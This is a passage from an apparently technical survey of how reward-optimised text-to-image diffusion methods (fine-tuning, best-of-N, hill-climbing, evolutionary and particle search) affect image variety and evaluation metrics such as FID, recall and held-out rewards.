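Searching for images with a high aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38, while CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Searching for a high CLIPScore raised it from 0.71 to 0.82, while the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.68. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. The aesthetic predictor favours stylised pictures that may stray from the prompt, and CLIPScore favours a literal match even if the image looks worse. The losses are only 2% to 3%. Chance could explain some of them, since the test used one image for each of 200 prompts and reported no error bars.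 The Gemini rating rose whichever score guided the search, so the search improved the images overall.

In the ensemble row, the search used all three rewards, so only Gemini's rating is held out. A paper that optimises several rewards and then reports only those has no independent check on its results.

Yeh and colleagues ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their method, Demon. At each sampling step, Demon draws a set of random noises and estimates the reward of the image each would lead to. It then combines the noises into one, giving positive weights to those with above-average estimated rewards and negative weights to those below average. They compared Demon with DOODL, which follows the reward's gradient instead.

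| Method and reward | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.34 | 0.00 | 0.202 | 0.216 |
| Demon, aesthetic score | 7.35 | −0.03 | 0.211 | 0.257 |
| Demon, ImageReward | 5.96 | 1.95 | 0.216 | 0.286 |
| Demon, PickScore | 6.14 | 1.39 | 0.245 | 0.312 |
| Demon, HPSv2 | 5.98 | 1.51 | 0.228 | 0.367 |
| Demon, all four | 6.53 | 1.81 | 0.236 | 0.356 |
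| DOODL, aesthetic score | 5.59 | −0.68 | 0.197 | 0.221 |

Optimising the aesthetic score raised it from 5.34 to 7.35 but left the average ImageReward score flat. The standard deviation of the ImageReward scores grew from 0.95 to 1.24, which suggests that some images improved and others got worse.

The four rewards have different scales, so each held-out gain is easier to interpret as a share of the gain from optimising that reward directly. PickScore rose by 0.009 when Demon optimised the aesthetic score and by 0.043 when it optimised PickScore, a share of about a fifth. The share is about a quarter for HPSv2 and zero for ImageReward. Much of the 2-point rise in aesthetic score therefore reflects what is specific to that predictor. Optimising any of the three preference models raised all four scores, which is much better evidence that the images improved.

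Yeh and colleagues suggest that gradient-free methods such as Demon resist reward hacking better than gradient-based ones, because DOODL lowered ImageReward to −0.68. But DOODL is the only gradient-based method in the comparison, and it also differs from Demon in other ways.

Averages can also hide how many images improved. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) counts, over 100 prompts, how often the image chosen by a method beats the baseline image on several rewards at once. The method was trained on HPSv2 scores. The baseline image had the higher ImageReward score on more than half of the prompts, so reporting only HPSv2 would have given too favourable a picture.

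A held-out reward model is a useful check only to the extent that it differs from the reward models the method uses. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) uses an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward in its method and holds out PickScore, HPSv2 and a second aesthetic predictor built on a smaller version of CLIP. The second aesthetic predictor is a weak check because it has the same design as the first and probably many of the same biases. A VLM checklist or a test such as GenEval would be more independent.

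Held-out rewards can also miss the same defects. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on PickScore, and its aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.92, the highest of any version they tested. But its colours were visibly distorted, and its GenEval score for colour accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Hong and colleagues saw malformed objects appear under every reward they trained on. Several common rewards score such images no lower than clean ones, so adding more of those rewards to the table would not reveal the problem.

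Held-out rewards can't detect lost variety either, because each one scores a single image at a time. Suppose the generator from the lighthouse example stops making paintings, and a held-out reward gives photographs 0.58 and paintings 0.54. The average held-out score rises from 0.56 to 0.58, which seems to confirm the improvement. If the held-out reward scored paintings higher than photographs, the average would fall, and an evaluator would suspect a gamed reward when the real problem is the missing paintings. Human votes on pairs of images for the same prompt can't detect lost variety either.

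The DrawBench test used only one image per prompt, so no score could have measured variety within a prompt. Ma and colleagues did notice a loss of variety in their ImageNet experiments, where they also computed FID.

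## Why papers that optimise rewards leave population metrics out

Many papers that optimise a reward report no score computed on a set of images. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, are unusual in explaining why. Their method tries many random noises at every sampling step and keeps those that lead to the highest reward. They evaluated it on brightness, file size, classifier confidence and CLIP similarity, and left FID and the Inception Score to future work. They note that scoring single images is now nearly standard in this research, and argue that a search without gradients cannot damage what FID measures.

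That argument is about how search changes a distribution, so only experiments on search can settle it. Researchers could also defend the omission by saying that the method should move away from the training data, that open prompts have no reference images, that FID is unreliable, or that the evaluation takes too much compute. Some of these points justify skipping a particular metric, but none justifies skipping every population metric, and in reward fine-tuning the omission can hide large losses of variety.

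### Moving away from the training data

People optimise a reward because they want something other than the base model's usual output. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the noises a generator is most likely to draw often don't produce high-reward images. If the reward favours glossy illustrations, a successful method makes fewer photographs, so its FID against real photographs gets worse.

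Staying close to the base model can also hold back learning. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on prompts that asked for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts for ten. The base model got the number right 1% of the time. Training raised this to 9% with a strong penalty for moving away from the base model, and to 28% without the penalty.

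Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, found a larger change in a public version of the same model, trained on the GenEval reward with Flow-GRPO, a form of GRPO for flow models. On prompts such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the base model met the whole request in 16% of its images, compared with 94% for the trained model. On eleven of these prompts, the base model failed in all 128 attempts, while the trained model succeeded 92% of the time. Those new, correct images worsen the method's score on any metric that measures distance from the base model.

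A researcher is therefore right not to treat that distance as a score to minimise. But a method can move away from the base model with or without losing variety. He and colleagues write the best possible result of training with a penalty of weight $\tau$ as

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, c)/\tau\big),$$

where $p$ is the base model and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted distribution: every image keeps some probability, but high-reward images gain at the expense of the others.

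In the lighthouse example, photographs have a reward of 0.6 and paintings 0.5. With $\tau = 0.1$, the probability of a photograph relative to a painting rises by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.1} = 2.72$, so the share of photographs rises from 50% to 73%. With $\tau = 0.01$, the factor is about 22,000 and almost no paintings remain. The table uses the single feature from the FID example, +1 for photographs and −1 for paintings.

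| Generator | Photographs | Average reward | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| Tilted, $\tau = 0.1$ | 73% | 0.57 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Collapsed | 100% | 0.60 | 2 | 0.5 |

Both optimised generators have moved away from the real images, but only the collapsed one has stopped making paintings, and it has the highest average reward in the table. The method's purpose explains why FID should rise somewhat, but it doesn't justify leaving out recall, which shows whether the generator still makes paintings.

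### Reference images and distrust of FID

FID against real images has no suitable reference set for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bicycle", and a general collection of photographs is a poor substitute. However, the base model can supply the reference, because it can generate as many images as needed for any prompt.

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and computed FID against the base model's images for the same 200 prompts. The FID was 47.3 after ordinary GRPO training, 42.4 with a penalty for moving away from the base model, and 36.3 with their own method, DRIFT. It was 5.8 with CADS, which changes only the sampling.

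The base model scores exactly 0 in this comparison, evidently because the same images served as both sets. A second set of base images, made from new noise, would have shown how much of each score comes from the limited sample. The gap between 5.8 and 47.3 is too wide for the limited sample to matter much, but the gap between 42.4 and 36.3 is harder to judge without this check.

FID measured against the base model also combines intended changes and lost variety in one number. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT had a worse FID than GRPO with the penalty (22.1 versus 18.1), but its images for each prompt differed more from one another. Their average squared distance was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for the other model, measured with DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity. An evaluator who reports this FID should therefore add a score that compares the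 generated images with each other, which needs no reference set.

Distrust of FID is better supported by evidence. FID did worse than chance at predicting which text-to-image models people prefer, and it can improve while the images stay the same. These flaws justify choosing another metric, but they don't justify reporting none. The rewards that replace FID also differ from human judgements on many images.

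The loss of variety also appears when measured with features other than Inception's. Liu and colleagues' GRPO run on PickScore halved the Vendi score and cut recall to 0.07. It also reduced the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, by 42% on DreamSim's features and 54% on CLIP's. A researcher who rejects FID could report any of these measures.

### The setup inherited from DDPO

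Much of the convention of leaving out population metrics goes back to DDPO, introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black et al., 2023). DDPO treats each sampling step as a decision and uses reinforcement learning to make decisions that lead to high rewards more likely. It needs only the value of the reward, not its gradient. To demonstrate this, the paper rewards small files, large files, high scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor, and a close match between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the image.

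The DDPO experiments tested whether reinforcement learning can raise an arbitrary reward, and they used simple prompts about animals. The prompts for the file-size rewards were the names of 398 animals from ImageNet, and those for the aesthetic reward were the names of 45 common animals. For the reward that measured the match with the prompt, the same 45 animals were doing something, such as riding a bike. Simple prompts suit this test because they make the effect of the reward easy to see, and the average reward directly shows whether the training worked.

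Clark and colleagues later trained on the same list of 45 animals, and Yeh and colleagues took their test prompts from it when they compared their search method with others on aesthetic score. Ramesh and Mardani wrongly say that their setup is exactly the same as that of Black and of Yeh. Their main experiment draws random labels from all of ImageNet's classes and uses brightness, file size and a classifier's confidence as rewards. Their work resembles the earlier papers mainly in reporting an average reward.

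Papers kept leaving out population metrics even though researchers knew about the risk. In a table comparing methods, Yeh and colleagues mark both DDPO and the method of Clark and colleagues as lacking "divergence control", meaning the ability to avoid mode collapse and keep distributional guarantees. An average aesthetic score over 45 animals cannot show that weakness.

Researchers could have computed population metrics for the animal prompts. ImageNet has about 1,200 photographs for a typical class, so a real reference set existed for most of the animals. Even without a reference set, they could have measured variety from several images per prompt. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 common animals with DDPO. The PickScore reward rose from 0.27 to 0.59, but the Vendi score fell from 79.0 to 39.2, and the trained model covered only 22% of the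 base model's variety.

Convention explains why papers that optimise rewards leave out population metrics, but it doesn't justify the omission. Using the same prompts and rewards as earlier papers is useful because it makes a new method's average reward comparable with theirs. Papers can also report a diversity score with little extra work.

### Variety lost in reward fine-tuning

Since Clark and colleagues described the collapse into near-identical images in 2023, several teams have measured the loss of variety in newer models. In the table, "distance" is the average distance between the features of images made for the same prompt. The two distance measures use different scales, so only changes within a row are comparable.

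| Source | Training | Reward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Liu | Flow-GRPO with penalty, GenEval | 0.64 → 0.94 | distance 0.36 → 0.24 |
| He and colleagues | GRPO, GenEval | 0.63 → 0.95 | distance 21.8 → 15.6 |
| He and colleagues | GRPO, legible text | 0.58 → 0.93 | distance 21.8 → 18.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* | GRPO, PickScore, older model | 0.27 → 0.59 | Vendi 79.0 → 36.9 |
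| Liu and colleagues, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* | GRPO, HPSv2 | 0.23 → 0.77 | Vendi 72.7 → 33.8 |

Every row starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium except the "older model" row, which starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. In every row, variety fell by between 17% and 54% while the reward rose sharply. *DiverseGRPO* names both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, a similar method that scales to larger sets of prompts, but its experiments measure only Flow-GRPO.

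According to Zhang and Liu, the same process raises the success rate and causes the loss of the other images. GRPO compares the rewards of a group of images, 24 in this case, then makes the sampling paths of the better ones more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. Because the amount of noise in each random step is fixed in advance, the network controls only the step's centre. It therefore improves by changing where each noise leads, until neighbouring noises end at the same well-rewarded image. In the limit, every noise would lead to one of the group's best images. Zhang and Liu describe this as best-of-N selection built into the weights.

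Some of the lost variety was in the base model's mistakes and isn't worth keeping. The base model gets prompts wrong in many ways, which increases the distance between its images. Zhang and Liu point out that part of the fall in distance from 0.36 to 0.24 came from the trained model getting more prompts right. The fall was largest, from 0.39 to 0.22, for spatial relations, where the base model failed most often. But they also saw the trained model draw these scenes in one stereotyped layout, which correctness doesn't require. Measuring the distance only among images that follow the prompt would separate the two effects.

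A version of the model trained without the penalty produced exactly what the prompt asked for 92% of the time on average, against 91% for the version with the penalty. But all its images had the same pale background, and different noise inputs led to almost identical compositions. Its success rate was also more than 10 percentage points below the base model's on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the version with the penalty. For "a white sandwich", the base model succeeded 28% of the time, the version with the penalty 84% and the version without it 3%.

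How much a penalty helps depends on its strength. The penalty that recovered little variety in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* had a weight of 0.001. With a weight of 0.01 on the GenEval task, He and colleagues kept a distance of 21.7, almost the same as the base model's 21.8 and well above the 15.9 of a matching run without a penalty. But the run with the penalty scored 0.81 on GenEval, compared with 0.94 without it, after the same number of training steps. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of the baseline in their *DiverseGRPO* experiments because it slowed the improvement in quality too much for a fair comparison at equal reward.

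Methods designed to protect variety do better than a uniform penalty. *GARDO* penalises only the images whose reward looks suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models, about 10% of each batch. It also gives more weight to good images that differ from their nearest neighbour in the group, and regularly replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained. It reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with a distance of 25.0, higher than the base model's.

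Held-out rewards sometimes show that training has done harm, but only when individual images get worse. When He and colleagues trained on GenEval without a penalty, the held-out HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 6.73 and the aesthetic score from 5.07 to 4.80, and the images had blurred backgrounds and visible artefacts. Held-out rewards don't show the harm when the training reward is a preference model. In the *DiverseGRPO* experiments on FLUX.1-dev, training on PickScore gave similar held-out scores with and without a diversity bonus: 1.40 and 1.35 on ImageReward, and 3.60 and 3.59 on UnifiedReward. But with the bonus, the images for each prompt were 14% further apart, and the FID against the base model was 62.5 instead of 68.7.

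Most of these figures come from papers that propose ways to fix lost variety, and researchers proposing a fix have a reason to choose a baseline that loses a lot of it. The baselines in *DiverseGRPO* and the first *GARDO* comparison had no penalty. Zhang and Liu, who had no competing method to promote, tested the public model with its penalty in place and still found that a third of the distance was gone. Reward papers on other subjects could have included the same test. Zhang and Liu scored more than 180,000 images for one analysis, and a fine-tuned model takes no longer to generate an image than its base model.

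### What it costs to evaluate a search

Cost is a more serious objection for methods that search at generation time, because they pay for the search again with every image. Ramesh and Mardani generate ImageNet pictures in 18 steps. At each step their method runs 20 rounds of search and tries four candidate noises in each round, so one image needs

$$4 \times 20 \times 18 = 1{,}440$$

function evaluations instead of 18. An FID from the usual 50,000 images would take 72 million evaluations, compared with 0.9 million for plain sampling.

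Ramesh and Mardani report that their slowest method, a tree search with 3,888 evaluations per image, takes less than a minute per image on one A100 graphics processor. If time is proportional to the number of evaluations, the 1,440-evaluation search takes up to about 22 seconds per image. Generating the 50,000 images for an FID would then take one processor up to 13 days, and a paper that compares six methods on three rewards would need many such runs. These images are also only 64 pixels wide. For Stable Diffusion, which they ran for 50 steps, the same formula gives 4,000 evaluations per image and 200 million for an FID, although their table repeats the ImageNet figure of 1,440.

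Each average in the paper's ImageNet table comes from 36 images, and the search for those images took about 52,000 evaluations. Thirty-six images are far too few for FID. After subtracting the mean, 36 points can vary in at most 35 directions, so the estimated variance would be zero in the other 2,013 directions of the 2,048-dimensional feature space.

The compute required is therefore a good reason to leave a 50,000-image FID out of a paper on search, but a weaker reason to leave out one that uses fewer images. Ramesh and Mardani found that running the 20 rounds only at intermediate noise levels, with a single round elsewhere, kept the rewards within 0.04 of the originals and took less than half the compute. With this shortcut and the VALE correction, which works with 10,000 images, an evaluator could estimate FID in fewer than 7.2 million evaluations, at most eight times as many as an ordinary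 FID for the base model needs.

Checking for repetition within a prompt takes even less compute. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* used 40 images for each of 40 prompts, and Zhang and Liu used eight for each of 200, so both tests needed 1,600 images. At 1,440 evaluations per image, that is 2.3 million evaluations per test, which would take at most ten hours on one processor by the estimate above.

Even a small check of diversity would have been informative, and it might have required no new images. The error bars in Ramesh and Mardani's tables show how much the reward varied over 20 generations for the same prompt, each with different random noise. Comparing the average distance across the 190 pairs of those images with the same figure for plain sampling would have given a first indication of whether the search keeps returning similar pictures.

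## What gradient-free search does to the distribution

Searching at generation time leaves the network unchanged, and Ramesh and Mardani argue from this that search cannot damage what FID measures. Whether that follows depends on which noises the search uses and how strictly it selects among them. A short calculation is enough to decide this for the simplest search.

### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, the generator makes $N$ images for a prompt from independent noises, and the search keeps the one with the highest reward. Let $F(r)$ be the share of the base model's images that score $r$ or lower. The search keeps an image $x$ if it is one of the $N$ images and the other $N-1$ all score lower. The density of the kept image is therefore

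$$p_N(x) = N\,p(x)\,F(r(x))^{N-1},$$

assuming that no two images tie. The factor that multiplies $p(x)$ runs from 0 for the lowest reward to $N$ for the highest. With $N = 4$, an image of median reward becomes half as likely as before, since 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5. Images in the top 37% by reward become more common, and all the others become rarer.

An image that the base model could never make has $p(x) = 0$, so it still never appears. Ma and colleagues rely on this when they compare search with fine-tuning, arguing that selected images stay within the learned distribution and that only its modes shift. That is correct for best-of-N, but the shifts can be large. Suppose 1% of the images for a prompt show a hand with six fingers, and the reward has a flaw that ranks those images above all others. Best-of-4 returns such a hand 4% of the time. With 96 candidates, the number in the FLUX.1-dev test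 described earlier, this happens 62% of the time.

The KL divergence from the base model measures the size of the shift. Let $u = F(r(x))$ be an image's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the base model's images $u$ is uniform, and among the kept images it has density $N u^{N-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_N \,\|\, p) = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The result doesn't depend on the reward or the model, so selecting by brightness moves the distribution as far, in nats, as selecting by a carefully trained preference model. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied language models, where the same answer can appear several times among the $N$ candidates. They proved that the formula is only an upper bound in this case, and that it is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. Images made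 from continuous noise almost never repeat, but the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives if the reward assigns many images the same score, as a coarse rating from a vision-language model can.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the output kept by best-of-$N$ beats a fresh one from the base model at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, as judged by the reward used to select it. This is because each of $N+1$ independent images is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of such comparisons with any reward that has no ties, even if the reward is unrelated to quality.

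### Two worked cases

In the earlier lighthouse example, the generator produces photographs and paintings in equal shares, and every photograph gets a reward of 0.6 and every painting 0.5. Best-of-4 returns a painting only if all four candidates are paintings, which happens 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.594. FID against the original mixture, computed on the same single feature as before (+1 for photographs, −1 for paintings), rises from 0 to 1.03.

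Beirami and colleagues use the same half-and-half case to show how far their exact divergence can fall below the formula. The exact value is 0.46 nats at $N = 4$, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, even when $N$ is so large that paintings have effectively vanished. The KL divergence from the base model can therefore stay small even when half of what the model could draw is lost.

The loss is smaller when the rewards of the two kinds overlap. Suppose rewards are normally distributed within each kind, and the average photograph scores one standard deviation above the average painting. Paintings then make up 26% of the output under best-of-4 and 14% under best-of-16.

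Search can also narrow a distribution that has only one mode. Suppose a base model produces a single number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is $-|x|$, which is highest at 0, the most typical value. Best-of-4 keeps whichever of four draws is closest to 0. The mean stays at 0, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.35, which gives a Fréchet distance of (1 − 0.35)², or about 0.43. About 32% of the original draws are more than one unit from 0, but only 1% of the kept ones are. Every kept value is at least as typical as the three discarded, but the set as a whole is much narrower.

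| $N$ | KL with a continuous reward (nats) | Share of paintings | Standard deviation with reward $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Fréchet distance with reward $-\lvert x\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 6.25% | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.0015% | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 4.55 | effectively 0 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

A reward may well favour typical images. A classifier is usually most confident about standard examples of a class, and Ma and colleagues found that selecting ImageNet pictures by classifier score reduced their variance until the output collapsed. They attributed this to the classifier judging one image at a time and to random search, which could pick from anywhere in the noise space.

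### The tilted distribution

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the candidates. If photographs scored 0.5001 instead of 0.6, paintings would disappear just as fast. The tilted distribution described earlier multiplies each image's probability by $\exp(r(x)/\tau)$, so the size of the gap matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) aim for this distribution at generation time in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*. They define it as the distribution $q$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, so no other distribution at the same KL divergence from the base model has a higher average reward. But it doesn't preserve variety. With the reward $-|x|$ and $\tau = 1$, the tilted version of the standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.69, and a smaller $\tau$ narrows it further. *Composing and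 Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) contains a similar demonstration with several modes. Its reward is the negative distance from the origin, and it simulates 100,000 samples for each of the models it combines. As the steering gets stronger, the target distribution itself loses variety because its probability moves towards the mode closest to the origin.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) makes a small change to best-of-N that brings it close to the tilted distribution. The search picks one candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, instead of always taking the best. For the lighthouse with $\tau = 0.1$, the tilted distribution has 73% photographs. Soft best-of-4 gives 68%, soft best-of-16 gives 72%, and ordinary best-of-4 gives 94%. The paper proves that the KL divergence between the soft version and the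 tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and that ordinary best-of-N with a fixed $N$ does not approximate the tilted distribution in general.

If a search returns one of $N$ finished images drawn independently from the base model, no image can become more than $N$ times as likely as before, whatever the selection rule. The KL divergence from the base model therefore cannot exceed $\ln N$. Reaching a tilted distribution 5 nats away takes at least 148 images per prompt, and 10 nats takes at least 22,000. Other methods avoid this limit by iteratively improving a noise sample or by selecting among partly generated images.

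### Hill-climbing from a starting noise

Zero-order search, which Ma and colleagues propose as a remedy for the collapse they saw, improves one noise by trial and error:

1. Draw a random noise, called the pivot.
2. Make $N$ candidate noises at a fixed distance $\lambda$ from the pivot.
3. Generate an image from each candidate and score it.
4. Make the best candidate the new pivot, and repeat.

Each output starts from its own random pivot, so if the pivots move only a little, the outputs stay about as varied as their starting points. In the simple case with the reward $-|x|$, suppose that $x$ is the noise itself and that the search moves each starting value towards 0 by at most a fixed total distance. If that distance is 0.5, about 38% of the values end at 0 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.65. If it is 2, about 95% end at 0 and the standard deviation falls to 0.11. Variety therefore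 depends on how far the search can move, which is the step size multiplied by the number of rounds.

Ma and colleagues saw this pattern on ImageNet. Small steps improved the reward more slowly, while large steps concentrated the chosen noises in the areas the verifier scored highest, so FID began to rise as the search went on.

Large steps cause another problem in a real generator, whose noise consists of thousands of numbers. The length of a noise vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is almost always close to $\sqrt d$ when the entries are $d$ independent standard normal numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has $d$ = 12,288, so the length is about 111, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Nearly all the noise used in training lies in this thin shell, so noise of a very different length is unlike anything the network was trained on.

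Ramesh and Mardani extend hill-climbing to the noise injected at every sampling step. At each step, their method, ε-greedy search, draws a random pivot and then runs the 20 rounds of four candidates described earlier. Each candidate is fresh noise with probability ε = 0.4 and a neighbour of the pivot otherwise. The network predicts the finished image for each candidate, and the candidate with the best-scoring prediction becomes the next pivot. Setting ε to zero gives zero-order search.

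The distance between two random noises is about $\sqrt{2d}$, and Ramesh and Mardani draw each neighbour at a random distance of up to $\lambda$ times that. Consider 20 moves with no fresh draws. In so many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the squared lengths of the moves add up. Each move adds $2d\lambda^2/3$ on average, and after $K$ moves the length is about

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{2}{3}K\lambda^2}.$$

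With their setting of $\lambda = 0.15$ and $K = 20$, the noise ends up 14% too long, which puts it about 22 standard deviations outside the shell. With $\lambda = 1$, the largest value they tried, the noise is almost four times as long as it should be.

Ramesh and Mardani found that rewards fell steeply as $\lambda$ increased, which they attribute to candidates so far from the Gaussian that the predicted images were meaningless. Occasionally a large $\lambda$ raised the reward but ruined the image, with the brightness reward producing completely white images and the compressibility reward producing images of a single colour. They advise reducing $\lambda$, but they also credit their method's success partly to its ability to leave the normal distribution. They suggest that the best noises may lie outside it, and that hill-climbing in the middle of sampling reaches them. Fresh draws return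 the search to ordinary noise, but any hill-climbing that follows moves it away again.

Their sample images also show a loss of variety. Across different prompts and search methods, the same few tricks raised the reward: blurring the content, shrinking or hiding the subject, and turning photographs into cartoons. Ramesh and Mardani find this regularity remarkable. The tricks also make images for different prompts more alike in the properties that the reward measures.

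Selecting at every step adds up even if every candidate is fresh noise. If a search keeps the best of $M$ fresh noises at each of $T$ steps, each step contributes the same divergence as one round of best-of-$M$, so the whole sampling path is

$$T\Big(\ln M - \frac{M-1}{M}\Big)$$

nats from the base model's. For $M = 4$ and the 18 steps that Ramesh and Mardani use on ImageNet, that is 11.5 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing among four finished images. The figure is an upper limit for the images themselves, because many choices along the path barely change the result. But it shows how little the guarantee of best-of-N carries over: an image can now become up to 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, times as likely.

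### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods improve a population of noises. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) tests two families. A genetic algorithm scores the images from a population of noises, picks high-scoring noises as parents, mixes the entries of two parents to make a child, and adds a small random change, called a mutation. An evolution strategy keeps a normal distribution instead of a list of noises. It draws samples, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones.

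Some of these operations respect the noise prior. Jajal and colleagues prove that a child is standard Gaussian noise if each of its entries comes at random from one of two independent Gaussian parents. The proof doesn't cover the selection step before mixing, because parents selected for their reward are no longer independent random draws, although their children usually still have about the right length. Mutations lengthen the noise, so Jajal and colleagues keep their standard deviation small, at about 0.1. For the evolution strategies, starting from the full Gaussian spoiled the images within a few rounds, because updates to the mean and spread moved the samples off the shell. Starting from a narrow distribution around one random noise sample worked better and made the search local.

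They also tried searching over rotations of a starting noise, which keep its length exactly constant. But a noise can have a typical length and still be atypical. A vector whose entries are all 1 has length $\sqrt d$, about the same as a typical noise, so a rotation can turn one into roughly the other, yet a Gaussian draw never looks like that. When PGPE, one of the evolution strategies, searched over rotations to make image files small, the median file shrank to 20 kB, compared with 105 kB for random search. Many of its images left out key parts of the prompt, and some were a single colour.

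Even a population that stays on the shell can lose its variety. Jajal and colleagues ran 15 rounds with 16 noises for each DrawBench prompt, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ImageReward. Random search reached an average best score of 1.41 per prompt, but the population's median stayed at 0.38. The genetic algorithm CoSyNE raised the best score to 1.61 and the median to 1.38, so most of its population had moved to high-reward noises. The spread of rewards within the population started high and then collapsed, more quickly when the algorithm chose each parent as the best of eight noises instead of the best of two. The sample images within a population also became very similar. The evolution strategy SNES kept a moderate spread of rewards throughout.

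Users who keep all 16 images will notice this convergence. For users who keep one image from each run, it matters whether separate runs, each with its own random start, converge on the same image. The spread within a population doesn't measure that.

Ye and colleagues' Spectral Evolution Search limits the search in another way, by splitting the starting noise into coarse and fine patterns, freezing the fine ones and evolving a normal distribution over the coarse ones. With four levels of splitting, only one number in 256 can change, so most of the noise remains a random draw. But those few numbers control the image's layout and overall structure, so searching over them can still make every composition alike.

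### Resampling particles

Particle methods are designed to sample from the tilted distribution. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Feynman–Kac steering. It generates $k$ images side by side, and each unfinished image is a particle. At a few checkpoints during sampling, the method estimates each particle's eventual reward and assigns the particle a weight, called a potential. It then draws $k$ particles at random in proportion to their weights, so particles with high weights may appear several times and those with low weights may disappear. The copies diverge as they continue with fresh random noise.

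The potentials $G_t$ must satisfy one condition. Multiplied along the whole path, they have to equal the tilt:

$$\prod_{t=T}^{0} G_t = \exp\!\big(r(x_0)/\tau\big).$$

Under this condition, the particles' distribution converges to the tilted distribution as $k$ goes to infinity. Poor reward estimates at the checkpoints don't change this limit, because the last potential corrects for them. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) extends the result to flow models. If the sampler is deterministic, copies of a particle stay identical to the end, so the sampler must inject noise for the copies to differ.

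The proof does not cover small $k$, and Singhal and colleagues use only four particles in their image experiments, with temperature $\tau = 0.1$. Their reward, ImageReward, ranges from −2 to 2, so a lead of one point makes a particle about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn when resampling uses the full difference in reward. At this temperature, random resampling often gives the same result as taking the particle with the highest reward.

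Resampling four particles reduces variety even when the reward has no effect. If their weights are equal, an average of 2.7 of the four have descendants after one resampling. After four resamplings, there is a 45% chance that all four images descend from a single particle at the first checkpoint. The images then share everything decided before that checkpoint, which may include the layout. Unequal weights speed up this loss of variety. Singhal and colleagues noticed that a potential based on the highest reward estimate so far can give less varied particles than one based on the change in the estimate, though it gave better prompt fidelity. Ye and colleagues compared several searches on the generator SDXL and also report that particle methods converged too early and lost variety.

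In their main comparison, Singhal and colleagues report the particle with the highest reward for each prompt. This adds a round of best-of-4 selection after the resampling, so the images are not samples from the tilted distribution.

Li and colleagues take a different route to the same target with soft value-based decoding (SVDD). Define the value of an unfinished image $x_t$ as

$$v_t(x_t) = \tau \ln \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\tau) \mid x_t\big],$$

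which is a kind of average of the rewards that the base model could still reach from it. If every sampling step chose the next state with probability proportional to the base model's probability times $\exp(v/\tau)$, the finished images would follow the tilted distribution exactly. The theorem needs exact values and exact sampling. In practice SVDD draws $M$ candidates for the next state, typically 5 to 20, and picks among them according to an estimated value.

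Li and colleagues recommend $\tau = 0$, which means always taking the candidate with the highest value. The target then becomes the base model's best-scoring images instead of a gentle reweighting of the base model. For 20 candidates over 50 steps, the formula for selecting at every step gives an upper limit of 102 nats.

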